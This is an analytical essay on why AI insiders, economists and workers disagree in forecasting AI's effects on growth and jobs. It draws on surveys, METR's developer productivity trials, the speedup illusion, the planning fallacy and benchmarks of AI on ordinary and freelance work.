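AI insiders and economists might disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how those abilities will affect the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while many AI insiders predict that the economy will grow by more than 10% a year. Cunningham thinks forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether AI that could transform the economy will arrive.

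Karger and colleagues tested this with their experts' answers and came to the opposite conclusion. They used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of forecasts into parts. You could simulate that spread by picking an expert at random, then a scenario using that expert's probabilities, then a growth rate from the range the expert thinks likely in that scenario. If you did this thousands of times, the growth rates would vary for four reasons. Each expert is unsure which scenario will happen, and experts disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Within a scenario, each expert is unsure what will happen to the economy, and experts disagree about that too.

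The researchers illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both think rapid AI progress would make a huge difference, so most of the spread comes from uncertainty about whether it will happen. The real experts' forecasts looked very different:

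| Source of the spread | Two imaginary forecasters | Experts on growth, 2045–49 | Experts on labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 7.8% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 3.1% | 26.3% | 51.5% |

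Less than 5% of the spread in the experts' growth forecasts came from the difference between scenarios. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlighted a similar figure from the study, 5.2%. Most of the spread came from experts being very unsure of their own forecasts, which also depend on things like wars, trade and the age of the population. When experts disagreed with one another, it was almost entirely about what would happen in a given scenario.

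This is good evidence about the people in the sample, but it doesn't show that Cunningham is wrong about the wider debate. The chance someone gives to rapid AI progress has little effect on their growth forecast if they expect such progress to have a modest effect on growth. Judging by the economists' medians, it would add about one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s, so two economists who gave it a 10% chance and a 40% chance would differ by only about 0.3 points in their overall forecasts. If both thought that rapid progress meant 17% growth, they would differ by more than four points.

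The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two experts could agree that progress by then will be moderate but disagree completely about AI in 2045, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the results, which means the method can't fully capture disagreement about explosive growth. Some AI professionals did forecast more than 10%, and the growth implied by the median Anthropic employee's answers is well above the cap.

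Disagreement in each survey tended to appear where the survey's design allowed it. Sacher and colleagues ran everyone's answers through the same economic model, so differences in implied growth could come only from beliefs about AI and its use. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions of AI in 2030, so most of the differences came from beliefs about the economy. Time savings, the largest factor in the Anthropic survey, don't fit neatly into either category, because the time a task takes depends on both how good AI is and how well people have fitted it into their work.

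The samples also differ. Anthropic's 1,334 employees work at a single company that has built its work around AI, and 91% of them expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Karger and colleagues' 27 industry respondents come from many companies, and the AI professionals as a group gave the rapid scenario only a 16% chance. If they had included a few hundred people who shared the views of Anthropic's employees, disagreement about capability would probably have explained much more of the spread.

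Timing probably also explains some of the difference, since most of Karger and colleagues' respondents answered at least six months before Anthropic's employees did. In September 2026, Morning Consult put the same questions to another 7,613 American adults. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month, while the growth implied by the median answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

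Some economists agree with insiders about capability but disagree about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable forecast. That is less than half of what Amodei has suggested, but nearly twice what the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected. Moll and Imas also point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario.

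The answer to Cunningham's question probably depends on who is arguing. Anthropic's employees and the American public disagree strongly about capability, while Amodei and the economists Moll and Imas disagree mostly about how quickly a capable AI can change an economy. Only the second dispute bears on whether insiders mistake capability for diffusion.

### How the question changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate for an even chance of this was 2047, though they disagreed widely, as Karger and colleagues also note. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their median estimate was 2116.

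The 69-year gap between the two dates can't be a forecast of slow diffusion, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the two dates should be almost the same.

One likely reason for the difference is that the second group first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a whole job may remind people of hard-to-automate parts that they forget when they think about tasks in general. If so, either the question about tasks produces dates that are too early or the question about jobs produces dates that are too late, but we can't tell which from the survey.

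The gap has lasted through several rounds of the survey. In 2016, researchers put the milestone for tasks about 45 years away and the one for occupations about 120 years away. In 2022, the median dates were 2060 and 2164. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they were 13 and 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so some of the shift may come from a different mix of people. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks had hardly moved and the date for occupations had moved more than 25 years later.

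These surveys all predate today's models, so their forecast dates are mainly of historical interest, but the lesson about wording still applies to newer surveys. Anthropic's employees forecast how much of their own work AI could do, which is close to the question about tasks. Karger and colleagues asked about the whole economy, which prompts people to consider everything that could slow change. This difference in the questions may explain some of the gap between the two surveys' results.

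### People who use AI at work

Ordinary users have more contact with AI than non-users but much less than Anthropic's employees, so they are useful for checking whether contact with AI makes people expect more disruption.

Far more Americans worry that AI will take jobs in general than that it will take their own. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 people, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang, describes surveys of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, but 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers to their industry.

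Expecting fast change is also different from fearing it. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which has surveyed both AI experts and the American public, describes experts as deeply optimistic and the public as increasingly apprehensive. An insider and a worried office worker could still forecast the same change.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of workers' fears. It surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

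Among users, those who spent ten more hours a week with AI also put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher on average, even when the researchers compared people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less fearful ones for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people become more afraid when they see AI do the central part of their job. Critics attribute a much stronger version of this pattern to insiders and early adopters. But a broad occupation such as "computer and mathematical" work covers many different jobs, so it's also possible that the jobs most at risk are the ones where AI is most useful.

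The Boston Fed survey points the other way. Bracha and colleagues asked workers who had some contact with AI whether it had made them more productive. After adjusting for differences such as income, industry and education, they estimated how likely each group was to worry about losing their job:

- 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive, who made up 47% of the sample
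- 21.2% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed, who made up 21%
- 6.1% of those who strongly agreed, who made up 6%

The workers who gained the most were therefore among the least worried. Bracha and colleagues suggest that these people feel secure because they have used AI to become more valuable to their employers, while those in the middle have handed tasks to AI without getting much in return. But the group with the largest gains probably contained fewer than 80 people.

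Anthropic found a result closer to Hartley and colleagues' in its interviews with Claude users, reported in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). About a fifth of respondents voiced concern about losing work to AI. Among those whose work AI had not slowed down, people with larger speed-ups were more worried. The few people whom AI had slowed down were worried too, and some of them were artists and writers who found it little help but feared that others would use it. Anthropic didn't ask directly about speed or job security, so Claude inferred both from what people mentioned. Everyone interviewed had a personal Claude account and chose to take part.

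The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Workers who feel more productive may be doing more or better work, which an employer would want to keep, while workers whose tasks now take a quarter of the time may wonder whether the employer still needs all their hours. Hartley and colleagues' study deserves the most weight because it covers about 7,500 people who use AI at work and includes direct questions about the chance of losing a job. In that study, contact with AI went along with a somewhat higher expectation of job loss, and may have caused it.

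Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where it could in principle speed up the most tasks. They conclude that the fears "are not borne out". That is premature for most of the forecasts, because the researchers began to ask workers who don't use AI about job loss only in March 2026, and the two-year period for the 20% average runs until March 2028.

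The average forecast is still startling, since a fifth of American workers is more than 30 million people. The typical worker's estimate was much lower than the average. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, and a smaller number of very high answers pulled the average up. Workers' expectations about losing a job for any reason have been fairly accurate. In 2024 they put the chance over the next year at 13% on average, and the actual rate was about 16%. The first of the AI users' forecasts, from early 2025, can be checked in 2027.

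## How does seeing a jump firsthand affect judgement?

Workers who use AI more think they are more likely to lose their job to it, but surveys can't show whether using AI caused that belief. Experiments provide better evidence of cause, and they suggest several ways that watching AI improve could lead people to expect change too soon, though people who watch it may also know things that others don't. Researchers have compared people's expectations of AI with its performance, but only on test questions and tasks lasting from a minute to a few hours. No experiment has tested whether seeing a new model distorts forecasts about jobs, so applying these results to employment requires inference.

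### Feeling faster than the clock shows

If AI makes work feel faster than it is, early adopters will overestimate what it could do for everyone else. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR that tested whether the feeling is accurate. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When they did, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

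On average, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Measurements showed that AI had increased the time by 19%. The programmers were still good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

This is direct evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, but it doesn't show that firsthand experience causes the mistake. The programmers already expected a large time saving before the study, and using AI during it didn't correct them. People further from the work made bigger errors. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39% and the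 machine-learning experts by 38%, so knowing more about AI made little difference.

Screen recordings suggest why the programmers didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for saving time.

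In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 Americans to predict how long 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, would take. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with the AI model GPT-4o. People predicted the unaided times accurately, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easy ones, but it made the work feel easier, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

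Evidence is mixed on whether experience strengthens this illusion. In Yu and colleagues' study, frequent AI users misjudged the time saved about as much as other people did. But *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used similarly short tasks, found that people who had already done a task with AI were less likely to agree that later tasks would be faster to do alone, even though AI had not significantly shortened the tasks. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that firsthand use increases overconfidence, but its tasks took only a minute or two.

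### Why METR's trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR reports the results of both trials as the change in completion time, so a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
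|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% (slower) | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% (faster) | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% (faster) | −15% to +9% |

METR's February 2026 update (METR, 2026) calls the second result a "speedup of -18%", which some people reposting it have mistaken for a slowdown. The minus sign means that tasks took less time. The estimate for the returning programmers went from a clear 19% slowdown to probably an 18% cut in time, which means working about 1.2 times as fast.

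Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that came up without AI. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

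In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so programmers had some idea of where AI would help. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped more than usual in those cases, the estimate rose to about 20%, but TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure.

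METR can't measure the gains of the people who are most enthusiastic about AI, because they no longer want to work without it, so we don't know whether they still overestimate their gains, or by how much.

METR considered several new designs, including giving everyone the same task so that participants couldn't withhold tasks. It piloted this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it can't show how much people overestimate the benefit of having AI at all.

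### Faster work and more valuable work

Someone can be right about how much faster they work and still overestimate how much more they achieve. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increases reported on three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

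METR gives an example of how the two can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would never have built the website without AI, and it may not matter much to the project.

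Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, although that knowledge could also have made them too cautious.

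The gap between how fast individuals work and how fast they make progress together is even larger across a whole company. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). After examining the company's data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

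Both numbers could be right, because making one kind of work faster only helps so much. In a July 2026 note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) gives a formula for the overall gain, U:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster they now code, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for having less of everything else. Suppose researchers spent 30% of their time coding and now code ten times as fast. If extra code can't replace anything else (σ = 0), they become 1.37 times as productive, as in the weak-links formula. They become twice as productive if σ is close to 1, and 3.7 times as productive if σ is 2. An employee who sees only the tenfold gain in coding can't tell which of these productivity gains applies to the company.

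Insiders' reports of their own speed are a poor basis for forecasts, although people use them that way. Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median twofold gain from a model released in late 2025, according to figures that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, and a later claim put the gain from its Mythos model at four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the second claim as meaning that AI helps as much as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour. Redwood thinks this is very unlikely, but says it would expect powerful AI much sooner if it believed the claim. In May, METR (2026) also judged a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

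### Judging AI as if it were a person

When we watch someone solve a difficult maths problem, we can usually assume that they can solve easier ones too. A person who makes the same assumption about AI could see it do something very hard and conclude that it can already do most office work.

With people, it is sound to infer how someone will do on easy questions from how they do on hard ones, and vice versa. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong students solve 60% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones, while weak students solve 10% and 70%. If this student gets a hard question right, the chance that they are strong rises from 50% to 86%, and their expected score on easy questions rises from about 83% to 91%. If they get an easy question wrong, their expected score on hard questions falls from 35% to 17%. But both inferences depend on the student finding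 the same questions hard as everyone else does.

In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply this reasoning to ChatGPT. They took 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the questions that people found hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on particular questions, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do.

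People's average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But they expected it to do better on questions humans find easy and worse on those humans find hard, so their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance, compared with 39% for predictions about people. The researchers also showed each participant one success or failure, on an easy or a hard question, and asked for a new prediction on a different question. A success raised expectations more when the question was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. The pattern was similar for ChatGPT and people.

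So people generalise from AI's performance much as they would from a person's. That could explain why someone who has just seen an impressive success overpredicts, but it could just as easily explain why someone who sees ChatGPT fail at a simple question dismisses it entirely. Insiders would overpredict only if they mostly noticed the successes, and the experiment didn't test that.

Dreyfuss and Raux also built a mathematical model of a firm that holds these beliefs. The firm adopts AI later than it should, because it judges AI by human standards, and then uses AI for too many tasks, including ones that people do better. The researchers didn't observe real firms. If the result holds in practice, insiders who predict fast adoption may be overlooking how AI's odd failures put other people off.

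The experiment used school mathematics and an early version of ChatGPT, so its figures are weak evidence about current models. But AI's strengths still differ from a person's. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did much better at programming than at tasks that need judgement. The models also designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

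### Plans that leave out the delays

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of expecting a project to go to plan even when they know similar projects ran late. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year thesis and how long it would take if everything went as badly as it could.

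| Forecast or result | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it could | 27.4 |
| Most realistic forecast | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as it could | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while forecasting. People mostly described the steps they planned and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When the researchers told people to connect their forecast with relevant past experience, the optimism disappeared.

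An insider who imagines AI replacing a firm's accountants could make the same mistake by listing the steps and leaving out obstacles such as incompatible software or a regulator who takes two years to reply. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. With the same proportional error, a five-year forecast would come true after about eight years. Geoffrey Hinton thinks his forecast about radiologists was off by a factor of three, a much larger error, so the planning fallacy alone probably doesn't fully explain forecasts like his.

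There is also a more basic problem with applying the planning fallacy to insiders. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but observers overestimated how long other people would take. The head of an AI company is an observer of hospitals and law firms. The planning fallacy fits Ford's forecast about its own self-driving cars, and the managers in McKinsey's survey who expected far more changes to their own firms' headcount than happened, better than it fits predictions about other people's jobs. Nobody has tested whether it affects forecasts of how fast AI will change work, so its role there is an inference, and a fairly weak one for insiders.

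### Generalising from an unusual workplace

AI companies employ skilled users, produce work that computers can check, and face few rules about who may do that work. If insiders treat their own workplace as typical, their forecasts should be fairly accurate there and less accurate for workplaces that differ more. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code fits this pattern, since it was much more accurate for Anthropic than for the rest of the industry, but it is a single case.

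METR's first trial shows how much the workplace matters even among programmers. Their projects averaged about ten years old and more than a million lines of code. AI slowed the programmers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The programmers also relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects, the kind of work a founder like Shumer does.

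In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on old code, which would explain why studies of programmers disagree so much. They know of no study designed to test this. METR's second trial is weak evidence against it. The newly recruited programmers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, but saved only 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the programmers from the first trial. The evidence is weak because the intervals for the two groups overlap and the trial had serious selection problems.

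There is stronger evidence that AI advances faster where computers can check the answer. Developers can train a model by letting it try a problem many times and rewarding the right answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly when success takes months to appear or people disagree about it. Lorica makes a similar point about METR's study of Anthropic, which relied heavily on tasks with clear answers. Insiders therefore see the fastest progress in their own trade, but they know this and may allow for it.

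The experts in Becker and colleagues' study knew that the programmers were experienced and the projects were large, but they still expected AI to save nearly 40% of the time. This is direct evidence that people adjust too little for an unfavourable workplace when they forecast how long a task will take. But economists made the same mistake as machine-learning experts, so it isn't unique to insiders. It is still an inference that insiders make this mistake about whole industries.

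### Who speaks and who gets heard

If insiders exaggerate to attract investors, their public claims should be bolder than their private ones, but the few comparisons available don't show this. For example, Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, yet its employees' answers to an internal poll were also very bold.

A better-documented case suggests the opposite. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed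 its early-warning threshold.

Here the insiders' public statement was more cautious than outsiders' reading of the same data. But a high number in a risk report is a warning sign, so the company had less reason to exaggerate there than in a pitch to investors. Outsiders also can't check the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

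Financial motives also can't explain the errors in METR's first trial. The economists had no AI product to sell and overpredicted as much as anyone. The programmers were giving researchers estimates of their past working time and had nothing obvious to gain from overstating AI's benefit.

Selection is easier to demonstrate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed completed its 2026 survey, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. People who used AI more, or who worked at start-ups, reported larger gains, so surveys are likely to overstate the gains. In METR's second trial, the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it, so trials like this one are likely to understate the gains.

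Publicity may also favour insiders' bold forecasts over their cautious ones. Shumer's essay reached tens of millions of readers, while few people remember that Chris Urmson said self-driving cars might be thirty years away. The claim about publicity is plausible but rests on examples, because nobody seems to have compared how often the press repeated bold and cautious forecasts that insiders made at the same time.

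### Judging the next model by this one's failures

People who haven't seen the newest models can instead underpredict how fast work changes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued that many forecasters assume future AI will be a cheaper and better version of today's. In 2013 Frey and Osborne still thought that computers needed programmers to write down rules for every situation. A few years later, economists described AI mainly as a machine for making predictions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities includes none of those that stood out by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and generating images.

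Erdil mainly criticizes Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on growth, about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of American work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, which is 4.6% of the total. Cutting the cost of those tasks by 15% makes them about 17.6% more productive, so the whole economy gains roughly 0.046 × 0.176, or 0.8%. If AI learned to do new kinds of task, so that it could affect 60% of work and 60% of that was profitable to automate, the same calculation would give 6.3%. Erdil thinks that most of AI's economic gains will come from tasks it can't yet do, which Acemoglu's estimate leaves out.

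The argument is only about AI capability, not how quickly firms will use it. Recent results support the claim about capability. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human's. The best agent's share rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. AI still fell short on about five projects in six, but plans based on the first figure would have been badly out of date within a year.

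METR's trials show how quickly evidence of this kind goes out of date. The 19% slowdown that people still cite as proof that AI users fool themselves came from early-2025 models. Later that year, the returning programmers seemed to be working faster with AI, and METR believes the true gain was larger than it measured. The experts who had forecast a time saving of nearly 40% were wrong about the tools they were asked about, but may have been only a year or two early.

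Insiders are better placed to avoid this mistake because they use models that nobody outside the company can try. METR's study of Anthropic dated each model from the day most employees could use it, and some of those models never reached the public. Outsiders have to rely on tests of released models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those models as increasingly hard to measure. So an insider who expects a big improvement may already have seen it, but that helps only in forecasting capability.

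Some people who have felt a large jump don't expect it to continue at the same pace. The median respondent in METR's survey thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, a rise of about 54% in a year. For March 2027 they forecast 2.5 times, a rise of only 25%. The respondents use AI heavily and were forecasting the effect on their own work. METR hopes to survey them again, which would let it compare these forecasts with what they report in 2027, though those reports would still be their own estimates of how much AI helps them.

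## How far has AI changed work by late 2026?

METR's respondents were rating their own work. Researchers who study many occupations find that AI can do a lot of office work acceptably, that people give it only part of that work, and that total employment has barely changed. The main exception is people in their early twenties. Fewer of them now work in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

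### What AI can do in ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the FutureTech group at MIT, is the broadest test of AI on ordinary work. The researchers started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which a language model would probably save at least 10% of a worker's time. They prepared up to two examples of each of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the job then scored the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

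Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Newer models did better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of usable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

If the failure rate keeps halving every two to three years, the best models will succeed on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. For example, a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would fall to about 7.5% by late 2030. In the first version of the study, with about half as many tasks, Mertens and colleagues projected 80–95% by 2029, so doubling the data made little difference. They call continued progress at this pace a fast scenario because the computing power used for AI may not keep growing as quickly. But the newest models they tested date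 from 2025, and AI has since improved quickly on harder tests.

The study also suggests why insiders expect sudden change. In METR's tests, mostly of software and research tasks, success drops steeply as tasks get longer. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 34% of ten-hour tasks on METR's curve, compared with about 53% on Mertens and colleagues' curve. When the curve is steep, a better model can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, whereas on a shallow curve success rises gradually on short and long tasks together. A programmer who has just seen AI improve suddenly may therefore wrongly expect accountants to see the same.

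Even a 70% success rate leaves a lot of checking to do. If a firm required 80%, the best models in the study could have handled only tasks of about five minutes. The test conditions also favored the models, because each prompt contained all the information they needed, which employees often have to find in old files or by asking a colleague. But the models had to keep their answers under 700 words, which may have hurt them on longer tasks.

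Whole freelance projects are harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real commissions in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, these took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5, recently reached 15.8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

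Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, each success would cost about $950, well above the average professional's fee, not counting the cost of checking the work. With the same spending, a model that succeeded half the time would cost $300 per success.

The Center also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice. People who watch a demonstration without trying to use the result could overrate AI in the same way.

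Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that score higher on such benchmarks to be more useful in practice. But they argue that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the projects tested are well defined and mostly self-contained.

### How much of that work people give to AI

Close to half of American workers use generative AI (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). The share of working hours spent using it is much smaller, and Narayanan cited an early estimate of 0.5–3.5%. Workplace use has mostly grown, but some recent surveys show it falling, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

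Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of American workers, from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation, then asked which they regularly did and which they had used AI for. People used AI in many occupations, most of all in management, business, finance and computing. But in most occupations, and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers used it.

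Two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all, which can't be because AI is better at one person's tasks than the other's. Exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could help with, explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores would predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more, and the founder of a small AI company has far more of that freedom than a bank clerk.

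AI companies can see how people use their products, but chat logs can mislead them about which jobs are changing because the logs usually don't include the user's occupation. Researchers classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. Many of the people editing outside those occupations were probably lawyers, researchers or managers doing it as part of a larger task.

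This problem also affects "observed exposure", Anthropic's measure comparing what AI could do with what people use it for. It starts from theoretical exposure, a 2023 rating by Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then counts a task only if people use its model, Claude, for it often enough at work. Tasks people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half.

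For example, suppose workers in some job spend 50% of their time on tasks they hand over to Claude, 30% on tasks they do with its help, and 20% on tasks they do without it. Tasks done with Claude's help count half, so the job's observed exposure is 50% + 15% = 65%.

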